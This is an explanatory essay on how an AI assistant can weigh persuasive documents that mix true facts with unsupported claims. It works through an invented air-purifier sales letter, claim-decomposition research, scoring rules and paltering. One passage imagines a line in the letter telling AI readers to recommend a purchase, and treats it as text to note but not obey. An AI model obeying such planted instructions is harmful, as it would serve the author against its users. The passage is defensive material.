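# How an AI assistant should read persuasive sources that mix real facts with dubious claims

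## What makes a persuasive document hard to read

People give reports and web pages to AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT and ask for a summary or for advice on what to do. Many of these documents are written to persuade. They include company white papers (reports that explain a problem and usually recommend the company's product), briefs that campaign groups send to legislators, and news stories from partisan outlets. Their writers choose facts to suit their aims, and some of the claims around those facts may have little evidence to support them.

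An assistant that reads a persuasive document well can tell its user which parts to rely on and how much. Spotting falsehoods is not enough, because the document may contain very few.

### The purifier brief

Here is an invented example, the purifier brief. A maker of classroom air purifiers writes to a school board:

> Asthma is common in children. Your district's published table shows an absence rate of 8.0% in January. Filters like ours reduce airborne particles, and official guidance favours better ventilation. From January to May we ran a pilot in 40 of your classrooms. Absences there fell 31%, from 8.0% to 5.5% (95% confidence interval 30.9 to 31.1). Our purifiers caused the fall. We would be glad to equip the rest of your classrooms.

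A 95% confidence interval is a range that statisticians put around an estimate to show how uncertain it is. The letter contains seven stated claims and leaves an eighth for the board to supply:

| | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asthma is common in children | Supported |
| B | The district's absence rate was 8.0% in January | Supported |
| C | Such filters lower particle levels | Supported |
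| D | Official guidance favours better ventilation | Supported |
| E | The company ran a pilot in 40 classrooms from January to May | Source's word only |
| F | Absences there fell 31%, from 8.0% to 5.5%, with an interval of 30.9 to 31.1 | Source's word only |
| G | The purifiers caused the fall | Unsupported |
| H | Buying the purifiers is the best use of the money (implied, never stated) | Unsupported |

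"Supported" means that evidence independent of the author backs the claim, as it does for A to D in the example. "Source's word only" means that the claim rests on the author's say-so, and "unsupported" means that it has neither kind of backing. The company's word is some evidence for E and F because the company was in a position to know whether it ran a pilot and what it counted there. It asserts G as firmly as F, but it was not in a position to know the cause, so G is unsupported.

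### Why a mixture is harder than a falsehood

A reader who catches a false claim in a plainly false document can discard the whole thing and lose nothing. The purifier brief is harder to judge because several of its claims are true. A board member who looks up the district's table will find the 8.0% figure there. If they go on to read about asthma, filters and ventilation guidance, they will find that the company is right about those too. By then, the pilot looks like one more fact from a careful source.

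That impression rests on a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader starts with no idea what share of a document's claims are true, draws four at random and finds that all four are true. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of a further success, then gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), about 83%, that the next claim is also true. But the claims a reader can easily check aren't a random sample, because an author who knows that anyone can look them up has every reason to get them right. Their accuracy is still some evidence of care, since a company that misquoted the attendance table would deserve less trust, but it is much weaker evidence about a figure that only the company has seen.

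The opposite mistake is to reject the whole letter because nothing supports G. That also discards the absence rate and the ventilation guidance, both of which the board may need whether or not it buys purifiers. No single level of trust fits the whole letter. Even a moderate level is too low for the district's own table and too high for the claim about cause.

### Claims, half-truths and degrees of belief

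A claim is a statement that can be true or false, whether the document states it or only implies it. The letter never states H, but H is still a claim. It is also an implied conclusion, which is something a document leads the reader to believe without stating it.

A half-truth is a set of true statements that someone has selected or arranged so that they mislead, mostly by implying a false conclusion. For example, an investment fund that beat the market in three of the past ten years might run an advertisement that lists only those three years, with the correct returns. A fact-checker going line by line would find no errors, but a reader would still come away believing that the fund usually beats the market. The purifier brief is less subtle, since the company also states G outright.

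Few claims in such a document deserve either full belief or none, so a reader needs degrees of belief and a way to change them. The prior is the probability that the reader gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio links the two: it is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

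posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it rained overnight, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then sees that the street is wet. If the street is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and 10% of mornings after a dry night, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability of rain rises to about 69%. But if the council washes the street every morning, the street would be wet either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of rain stays at 20%.

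A lot of the true material in persuasive documents is weak evidence for their main claims, because it is about as likely to appear whether or not those claims are true. For example, the seller of a useless product can open with the same public statistics as the seller of a good one. A reader should believe the statistics, but seeing them in the document should hardly raise the reader's confidence that the product works.

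Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often such claims prove true. If a reader marks a hundred claims as 70% likely and about seventy prove true, the reader is calibrated at that level. You can't judge calibration from a single claim, because claims correctly rated 70% likely still prove false about 30% of the time. A reader can also be calibrated without telling good claims from bad ones. If 60% of a document's claims are true, a reader who rates every claim 60% likely is perfectly calibrated but has only given one verdict on the whole document.

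### Epistemic vigilance

People face a version of this problem whenever someone tells them something. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for coping with the risk that others will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. They call what these mechanisms do "epistemic vigilance" ("epistemic" means "about knowledge"), which, put simply, is adjusting trust to a source's competence and motives.

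A reader therefore has to ask whether the source is competent, and so likely to know the truth, and whether it is well-intentioned, and so likely to tell it. A source can have one quality without the other. For example, an honest company can run a sloppy pilot, and a company with excellent engineers can leave out the results that would hurt sales. Sperber and colleagues think motive is the bigger problem. They argue that other people are mistaken about as often as we are and know things we don't, so relying on their competence might benefit us even if we did it blindly, but their interests rarely match ours exactly.

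The argument also helps to explain why persuasive documents mix true and dubious claims. A listener wants information that is true and relevant, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener. The speaker therefore does best to say whatever is most likely to have that effect, true or false. In a footnote, Sperber and colleagues add that if truth and falsehood would serve equally well, truth may be the better choice because it is generally easier to manage. They don't apply this to sales letters, but it extends to them easily. An author who reasons this way will use true statements as long as they serve, and weaker claims when those run out.

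On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but it is not the same as suspicion. People walking down a crowded street trust each other not to collide, but they still watch where the others are going. The watching is mostly too slight to notice, and becomes closer when somebody behaves oddly. Sperber and colleagues hold that trust in what people say works the same way, and that we could not have so much of it if nobody were vigilant.

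Not every psychologist agrees that people are vigilant by default. In experiments in the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked participants to learn supposed Hopi words from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal after each sentence told participants whether it was true or false, and on some trials the experimenters distracted them while they processed the signal. Participants later tended to remember the false sentences from those trials as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement first and examine it afterwards, if at all. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. If that reading is right, people's vigilance depends on how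 much the answer matters to them. A board member with a budget to defend would then read the purifier brief more critically than a clerk told to shorten it.

Philosophers have a related dispute about what a reader is entitled to believe. One camp, which goes back to John Locke, holds that another person's word gives us knowledge only if we have independent grounds for accepting it. The other, which goes back to Thomas Reid, holds that trust in testimony is justified by default. Tyler Burge, a modern member of the second camp, holds that we may accept what others present to us as true unless we have stronger reasons not to. A seller's stake in the sale is plausibly such a reason, so both camps could ask for more than the company's word on the 31%.

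The theory also treats understanding a message and accepting it as separate steps. This distinction applies directly to an assistant, which can accurately report what the purifier company claims without believing the claim or repeating it as fact. Much of the rest of the theory may not apply. According to the theory, people's vigilance evolved together with their ability to communicate. A language model has no such history, and experiments are needed to find out whether it reads vigilantly.

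### What developers ask of their models

Two leading AI developers have published how they want their models to treat such documents. One is Anthropic, which trains Claude on a long statement of intended values and behaviour. That statement, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), separates the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from everything else that enters a conversation. Documents and search results belong to the second group, called "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with judgment. It might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool, for instance, while showing "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Claude should treat any instructions inside a document as information about the document. If the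 purifier brief ended with a line telling AI readers to recommend a purchase, Claude should take note of the line but not obey it.

Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to be calibrated in its confidence. They reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and say that being unhelpful has real downsides. An assistant that only warned the school board that the letter is marketing would fall short of this standard, as would one that repeated G as fact. Their guidance on scepticism is limited, though, because its examples judge whole sources, such as a sound tool or a poor website, and the purifier brief can't be judged as a whole.

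OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives its aim as good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. An earlier version had a part headed "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained as helping users make their own best decisions, partly by not steering them with an agenda.

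In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that a model's factual stance doesn't drift with the tone of a conversation. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the October text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model anything about difficult cases. A letter in which four of eight claims are sound is a fairly difficult case.

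Both companies present these documents as targets. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI writes the Spec to run up to about three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and gives several reasons why the two diverge. For example, training lags behind the text, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. OpenAI also says that some behaviours, including expressing calibrated uncertainty, may need their own training techniques.

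## Splitting the document into claims

The table of claims A to H lists a separate verdict for each part of the purifier brief. To build such a table, a reader has to split the text into atomic claims, each of which contains one assertion and can be checked on its own. Researchers call this decomposition and developed it mostly to check AI-written answers and short claims from news and social media, so their results apply only indirectly to long persuasive documents written by people.

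### The steps in order

An assistant reading the purifier brief would go through six steps:

1. Select the sentences that assert something checkable. The letter has seven sentences, and the last one ("We would be glad to equip the rest of your classrooms") is an offer, which leaves six.
2. Resolve references. "There" in "Absences there fell 31%" means the 40 pilot classrooms.
3. Decontextualise, which means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the document. "Absences there fell 31%" becomes "Absences in the 40 pilot classrooms in this district fell 31% between January and May".
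4. Split any sentence that asserts more than one thing. The sentence about filters and official guidance gives two claims, C and D.
5. Record who makes each claim and how surely. The company reports F from its own pilot, and it asserts G without a hedge.
6. Label each claim as supported, source's word only or unsupported, going by evidence that is independent of the author.

Six sentences give seven claims, A to G. H is missing because no sentence states it. The clearest sign of H in the letter is the offer, which the first step removed. An assistant should therefore keep the sentences it sets aside, since they can show what the author wants. Finding implied conclusions still takes a separate step.

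Choosing which parts of a document to split into claims can be difficult. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, sorted 2,907 sentences from long Chinese-language answers into facts, opinions, instructions and others, and then split only the facts. Facts made up 85% of the sentences, so the rule discarded little. A campaign brief may well contain more opinion, and its argument may depend on that opinion. Some sentences also mix fact and opinion. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". A checker can count the stars and stripes but can't check "iconic", so the extracted claims should leave that word out.

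### Where the steps come from

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured how accurate AI-written biographies were. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. So they split each biography into single pieces of information, which they called atomic facts, checked each one against Wikipedia and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%.

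Under this definition, a fact is supported or unsupported relative to a chosen source of knowledge. Wikipedia is a reasonable choice for biographies. For the purifier brief, the choice could decide the result. An assistant that checked F against the company's own website might find the same 31% there and mark F as supported. Min and colleagues also warn that their score may not suit nuanced human writing that deceives on purpose or by implication.

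Two years later, Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, which adds a step for ambiguity. A language model selects the checkable sentences, looks for wording with more than one reading, and then splits the sentences into claims. It treats an ambiguity as resolvable if a group of readers would probably agree on the reading, given the context. For example, a sentence might say that AI has advanced clean energy and farming at companies A and B. It could mean that both companies advanced in both fields, or that each advanced in one. Readers can match each company to its field if they know from the context that A builds solar panels and B saves water on farms, but not if they know only that both are environmental pioneers. In the second case, Claimify sets aside the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. When it fills in missing context, it usually puts the addition in square brackets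 so that a checker can see which words the model inferred.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They found that 99.0% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the source text. Another method, VeriScore, did equally well on that measure (99.2%) but captured only 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify.

Setting unclear sentences aside works badly for a persuasive document, where the unclear sentence may be the one that matters, though it makes sense when the aim is to avoid misquoting a text. The purifier company writes that absences in the pilot classrooms fell "from 8.0%", which is also the whole district's rate for January. It is unclear from the letter whether those classrooms happened to match the district or the company used the district's rate as its starting point. An assistant should keep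 F in the list, note both readings and suggest that the board ask which is right.

More recent work focuses more on the links between claims. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to perform four steps in one pass. It finds the checkable part of a sentence, makes it self-contained, lists relationships such as attribution, cause, time and negation, and then splits the sentence without losing them. Listing the relationships matters because splitting easily breaks them.

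### What splitting can lose

Pronouns are the simplest case. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits a sentence about Einstein's 1905 theory and his Nobel Prize. The second half becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without the first half. The paper's system flags the pronoun and replaces it with Einstein's name.

When a sentence is split into claims, a date or time that appears in only one half is missing from the other. Tran and colleagues give the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline". After the split, "The website went offline" has no time attached.

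That split also loses the word "because". Tran and colleagues instruct their model to split "A because B" into A and B, which can both be true even if B didn't cause A. If the purifier company had written "Absences fell because we installed purifiers", the same rule would produce "Absences fell" and "We installed purifiers". The list would then omit G, the claim the board most needs to question. A splitter has to list the causal link as a separate claim.

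Hedges are easy to lose because sentences are shorter and read better without them. One climate text reported what people "said they thought", and a splitter using FActScore's method turned this into an unqualified statement of belief. Losing a hedge can also be unfair to the author. If a company writes that purifiers may reduce absences and the assistant checks whether they do, the assistant attributes to the company a claim it never made.

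Splitting a document into claims can also drop attributions such as "according to". Tran and colleagues cite the sentence "Facebook post says series of 11 photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic", which the same kind of splitter broke into two claims that played down the Facebook post. This is a form of attribution drift, in which "the company says X" becomes "X" when a document is retold. It also happens in ordinary AI answers. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's search assistant had repeated a Guardian writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as fact.

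Keeping the attribution inside the claim causes a different error. A careless checker could mark "The company says that absences fell 31%" as supported because the company does say so. It is safer to record the source separately and check the claim that absences fell 31%.

Some details can be left out of a claim without affecting the fact-check. To find out which ones matter, Metropolitansky and Larson propose writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both versions, and seeing whether the verdict changes. One example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, so the missing context could reverse the verdict. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency needs no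 further detail, since only one court fits. When they ran the test with Google searches, about 19% of Claimify's claims still lacked context that changed the verdict or the grounds for it. The three other methods did slightly worse, at about 22%.

### How finely to split

Splitting has no natural end, and taken too far it produces claims that are true but useless. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but someone could go on to extract "California exists".

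In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) looked for the best number of facts to include in each claim. They gave several small AI checkers claims containing different numbers of facts and recorded each checker's confidence, meaning the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". When the checkers could look up passages, a version of Llama 3 was most confident with single facts, while a version of T5, an older model, was most confident with four at a time.

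Lu and colleagues then trained a splitter to suit its checker. At each step the splitter either cuts a claim in two or leaves it whole, and it is rewarded if the checker's confidence rises. On claims of two or four facts from Perplexity's assistant, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On ChatGPT's claims, confidence rose but accuracy did not reliably improve. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, checked against retrieved passages, the trained splitter produced the highest confidence of the five methods and the lowest accuracy (65%, against 81% to 89% for the others). A checker's confidence is therefore not a safe guide to how finely to split claims.

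Another approach is to keep the context but store it separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a complicated claim as a core fact with qualifiers attached. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes the core fact "France has a population of 64.5 million" and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores zero when treated as one claim, but two out of three under TriQua, which also shows which part is wrong. Qualifiers can also record a claim's source, which suits the fifth step of the procedure.

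The partial score is less suitable for persuasive documents, because a claim with a false core and two correct qualifiers also scores two out of three. If F were false, the board would gain nothing from knowing that the company had given the right months and the right number of classrooms.

A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever two parts could deserve different labels or need different evidence. F contains a starting rate, a final rate, a percentage fall and an interval, but all of them come from the company's own pilot, so one label covers them, though someone checking the arithmetic would separate them. F and G must stay separate because the company could have measured the fall correctly and still be wrong about the cause. An assistant that retells them as "the purifiers cut absences by 31%" merges a reported measurement with an unsupported explanation.

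### When splitting helps and when it harms

Experiments have had mixed results on whether smaller claims are easier to check, partly because researchers have handled the evidence in different ways.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, balances missed cases against false alarms, and gives the true and false groups equal weight.

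| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with labels predicted by a model, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with labels predicted by a model, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

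Splitting gave a clear gain only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a correct label. The score of 0.627 is an upper limit on what to expect in practice, because the annotators' labels gave away part of the answer. With predicted labels and repeated evidence, the result was much worse than without splitting. Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence without labels on two other collections. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on a set of 1,181 claims from many fields, and hardly changed on a set of 163 claims about COVID-19.

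For the purifier brief, this means looking for evidence on each claim separately. The district's table bears on B, and the ventilation guidance bears on D. Neither is evidence about whether the purifiers caused anything. An assistant that considers all the material together when judging G may mistake relevant-looking documents for support.

Akhter and colleagues also found that labelling a sub-claim "unverified" did less damage to the final verdict than labelling it wrongly. One of their two labelling models marked 35% of sub-claims "unverified", and the other marked 16%. The first model was clearly worse at labelling sub-claims, but the final verdicts based on its labels were nearly as good, provided that each sub-claim had its own evidence. However, it caught only 4% of the false sub-claims, while the other model caught 31%. An assistant that can't find evidence for G should therefore label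 it unsupported rather than guess, but it shouldn't use that label to avoid looking.

Tran and colleagues report better results for splitting. They used one small model, Qwen3-8B, to split claims and a version trained for fact-checking to judge them. They compared three settings on five public collections of claims:

| Collection | No splitting (accuracy) | CREDENCE splitting | FActScore-style splitting |
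|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (public health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Tran and colleagues instruct their splitter to keep names, numbers and reporting verbs, and it never did worse than no splitting. The FActScore-style splitter did worse than no splitting on three of the five collections, which they attribute to over-splitting and the loss of hedges and sources.

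Two claims in SciFact illustrate why splitting produced such a large gain there. Both describe the effects of a gene in lab-grown nerve cells. They share two assertions but differ in the third, which is that the gene delays the loss of certain cells in one claim and causes the loss in the other. SciFact marks the "delays" version as supported and the "causes" version as refuted. When the checker was given each claim whole, it accepted both, apparently because the evidence for the two shared assertions was strong. After the split, it accepted those two and rejected "causes". The same mistake is possible with the purifier brief, where the strong support for C can make G look supported as well.

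Some of that gain may come from how the verdicts were combined rather than from splitting. Tran and colleagues describe their rule in one place as a majority vote and in another as rejecting the whole claim if any part is refuted. In their SciFact set, 124 of 188 claims are false, so a rule that favours rejection would raise accuracy even with poorly split claims.

Liu and colleagues found that a strong model checks short claims better without splitting them when the evidence is already at hand. With Qwen3.5-397B, direct checking scored 86.2 on their F1 measure, while the three splitting methods scored between 81.1 and 85.9. A smaller version of Qwen showed a wider gap, with 87.6 for direct checking and 83.5 for the best splitting method. Splitting made the checker too strict, because one rejected fragment was enough to reject a claim that was true overall. Their test supplied the evidence,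 so it could not show whether smaller claims help a model search for evidence.

The number of sub-claims also affects accuracy. Magomere and colleagues compared several splitters across six test settings. FActScore's method produced an average of 23 sub-claims per text and led to a macro-F1 of 65.5. Lu and colleagues' trained splitter produced fewer than two and led to 65.9, while Magomere and colleagues' own method produced about eight and led to 71.8. On long Copilot answers, very coarse splitting caught only 8% of the answers that contained unsupported material, while the method that produced about eight sub-claims caught 50%. Persuasive documents are often mostly true, and a checker that treats a long passage as one claim tends to accept it if most of it is true.

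Accuracy is therefore only part of the case for splitting the document. A strong model may judge G correctly without a formal procedure, and using one on a single short claim can make the judgment worse. But no single verdict fits the whole purifier brief, so the board still needs a separate verdict on each claim.

### Combining the verdicts

Once every claim has a label, it is tempting to add them up. FActScore takes an average:

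score = number of supported claims ÷ total number of claims

Min and colleagues acknowledge that this gives every fact equal importance, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, makes the same assumption. The assumption does little harm in a biography, where no argument depends on the facts, but it fails for a document that argues for a conclusion, because the author can raise the score without improving the argument.

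In the purifier brief, 4 of 8 claims are supported, or 50%. If the company adds eight true background facts, such as the number of schools in the district and the year it opened, the score rises to 12 of 16, or 75%, even though G is still unsupported. Over-splitting has the same effect even when the company adds nothing, because a splitter that extracts "the district exists" adds a supported claim to the count. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that trivial sub-claims inflate scores in this way.

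Another option is the any-false rule, under which a text passes only if every claim in it passes. Lu and colleagues use this rule, and Magomere and colleagues apply it to single sentences. Adding true claims to a text can't offset a false one. But longer texts are more likely to fail by mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, a text with eight claims, all true, passes about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and one with sixteen passes about 44% of the time. The rule also gives a wrong date in the background section the same weight as a false claim about the product.

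Magomere and colleagues score whole answers with a compromise, the harmonic mean, which low values pull down more than they do an ordinary average. An answer passes if its score exceeds 0.5. Suppose a checker gives seven claims a probability of 0.95 and an eighth, the crucial one, a probability of 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.84, but the harmonic mean is 0.46, so the answer fails, as it should. Adding eight background facts at 0.95 raises the harmonic mean to 0.62, and the answer passes even though the crucial claim still has a probability of 0.10.

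Padding works against both kinds of average because they count claims without asking what each one is for. The remedy is to give each claim a weight:

weighted score = total weight of supported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

A claim's weight is how much less likely the conclusion would be if the claim were false. The conclusion here, H, is that the purifiers are the best use of the money. A, B and D hardly matter to it. C matters more, because purifiers that didn't remove particles would be unlikely to reduce absences. E, F and G matter most, because the company's case depends on the pilot and could fail if any one of them were false. With made-up weights of 1 each for A, B and D, 3 for C, and 8 each for E, F and G, the total is 30. The supported claims, A to D, account for 6 of that, or 20%. The eight background facts have a weight of zero, so adding them leaves the score at 20%.

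The weights are judgments that depend on the question. If the board asked whether to improve ventilation by any means, D would become one of the most important claims in the letter and F would matter much less. An assistant needs to know what the user is deciding before it can say which claims matter.

Even a weighted average can hide how the claims in an argument depend on each other. The claim that the purifiers caused the fall (G) can be true only if there was a fall in the pilot (F), which can be true only if there was a pilot (E). So G can't be more probable than F, nor F more probable than E. The any-false rule is the right one for a chain like this, as long as it covers only the claims that the conclusion needs. That makes G the claim for the board to examine first, whatever share of the letter is true.

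## Finding conclusions that true statements suggest but do not support

Suppose the purifier company had left out the sentence "Our purifiers caused the fall." Every remaining claim in the letter could be true, and a board member would probably still believe that the purifiers work. An assistant that checked each claim separately would find nothing to correct, because the letter would no longer state the claim that matters.

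Splitting a text into a list of claims can also lose the connections between them. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story about Amy, Mike and John. In the true version, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the misleading version, the outing with John comes first, so it seems to have provoked the violence. Both versions contain the same individual facts, so checking each fact separately cannot distinguish them.

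Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the conclusion it encourages differs from the one the evidence warrants, whether or not each statement in it is true. Yi's example is a social media post with correct figures for changes in US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. Readers will take the figures to mean that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. The post gives too little emphasis to the pandemic and its temporary relief programmes, which also affected the figures.

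### Five ways to mislead with true statements

| Method | True statement | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Electronic gadgets mandatory for e-census in 2023" | People must buy a gadget (the government will provide them) |
| Selective comparison | "Our exam results are up 10% since 2021" | The school is doing well (2021 was its worst year) |
| Suggestive order | "The minister sold her shares. The company announced a loss." | She sold on inside knowledge (the announcement came first) |
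| Implied cause | "Crime has fallen 10% since the mayor took office" | The mayor's policies reduced crime (it fell as much in nearby cities) |
| Fact outside its scope | "In trials, the medicine was safe for adults", in a leaflet for parents | It is safe for children (nobody has tested it on them) |

The census example comes from *Beware of deception* (2023), which counts an omission as a half-truth only if it is intentional. But intent is hard to establish from a text, and an accidental omission would mislead a school board just as badly.

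The methods overlap. The poverty post, for example, implies a cause by omitting the relief programmes. An assistant doesn't have to decide which label fits best, as long as it can name the fact that would change the reader's conclusion.

### Why writers use true statements to mislead

Paltering is the psychological term for actively using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company whose sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. If a negotiator asks how sales will do next year, "I expect sales to grow" would be a lie, while "Over the last ten years our sales have grown consistently" would be a palter. The palter works because people expect an answer to be relevant to the question, so the listener takes a statement about the past as a forecast.

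In one of their experiments, 550 online participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or lie that it had never had any. Others could tell the truth or palter, by replying that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. Of those offered the palter, 71% chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie, even though the lie carried a higher chance of a sale and a small bonus (80% against 60%). Participants also rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie (4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale). But in other experiments, people who had been deceived judged the two about equally harshly once they learned the truth.

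Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied outright in at least some. The experiments are a safer guide than this survey. Francesca Gino, a co-author, lost tenure at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where Gino's co-authors list who collected the data for this paper, three of the four say she was involved in data collection for the executive survey but not for the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

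People who write white papers have the same reasons as car sellers to mislead with true statements. They also have another reason, since fact-checkers look mainly for false ones.

### How much harm falsehood checks can miss

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared the effects of flagged falsehoods and other vaccine-sceptical content on Facebook. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured how the headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, weighting each link by its views.

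Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US user, according to *Study*, an account from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

The flagged links were more persuasive to people who saw them, but few people did. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. One Chicago Tribune headline, which began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline mentioned the vaccine and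 the death together and left readers to connect them.

These figures are predictions from survey answers, not counts of people who went unvaccinated. Fact-checkers may also have missed some false links, so unflagged links aren't necessarily accurate. Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, removing every flagged falsehood would have prevented only a small part of the harm.

### How to find an implied conclusion

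An assistant can look for implied conclusions in four steps:

1. Write the implied conclusion as a full sentence. A good way to find it is to ask what the author wants the reader to do, and what the reader would have to believe before doing it.
2. List the links that the conclusion needs, meaning everything that must hold for it to follow from what the text states.
3. For each link, look for the passage that establishes it. A passage that only makes the link plausible doesn't count.
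4. Look for the missing comparison. If the text credits something with a change, find out what happened in similar cases without it.

Current models seem to manage the first step fairly well. Yi gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a claim and some brief context, without the evidence fact-checkers had gathered. The models could often work out what readers would conclude, but they were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it had left something out or moved it out of context. That isn't surprising, because a reader can't see from the text alone that a fact is missing.

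The later steps therefore often require other sources. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a way to detect misleading omissions by comparing an article with related coverage and writing out the missing fact. Some earlier methods recorded only that something was missing. Writing out the fact helps a user more than a warning that the letter may be incomplete, because the user can check a sentence such as "The district's absence rate in May was 5.9%."

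An assistant can start by looking for missing comparisons. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a language model sorted the omissions that a detection system had found in news items. Misinformation left out comparisons and the views of people with a stake in the story more often than real news did. Real news also had omissions, though more often of complexity, so an omission alone is poor evidence of deceit.

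Turning the statement into a direct question also helps. A palter touches on the issue without answering the question, which is easy to miss until someone writes the question down. For the purifier brief, the question is "Did absences fall further in classrooms with purifiers than in classrooms without them?" The 31% figure covers only the classrooms with purifiers, so it doesn't answer the question, even though it seems to.

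### The missing comparison in the purifier brief

To get from the letter to H, that buying the purifiers is the best use of the money, a reader needs at least five links:

| Link | Support in the letter |
|---|---|
| Absences in the pilot classrooms fell | The company's own figures (F) |
| They fell further than they would have without purifiers | None |
| The purifiers made the difference | The company's assertion (G) |
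| The other classrooms would benefit as much | None |
| No other use of the money would do more good | None |

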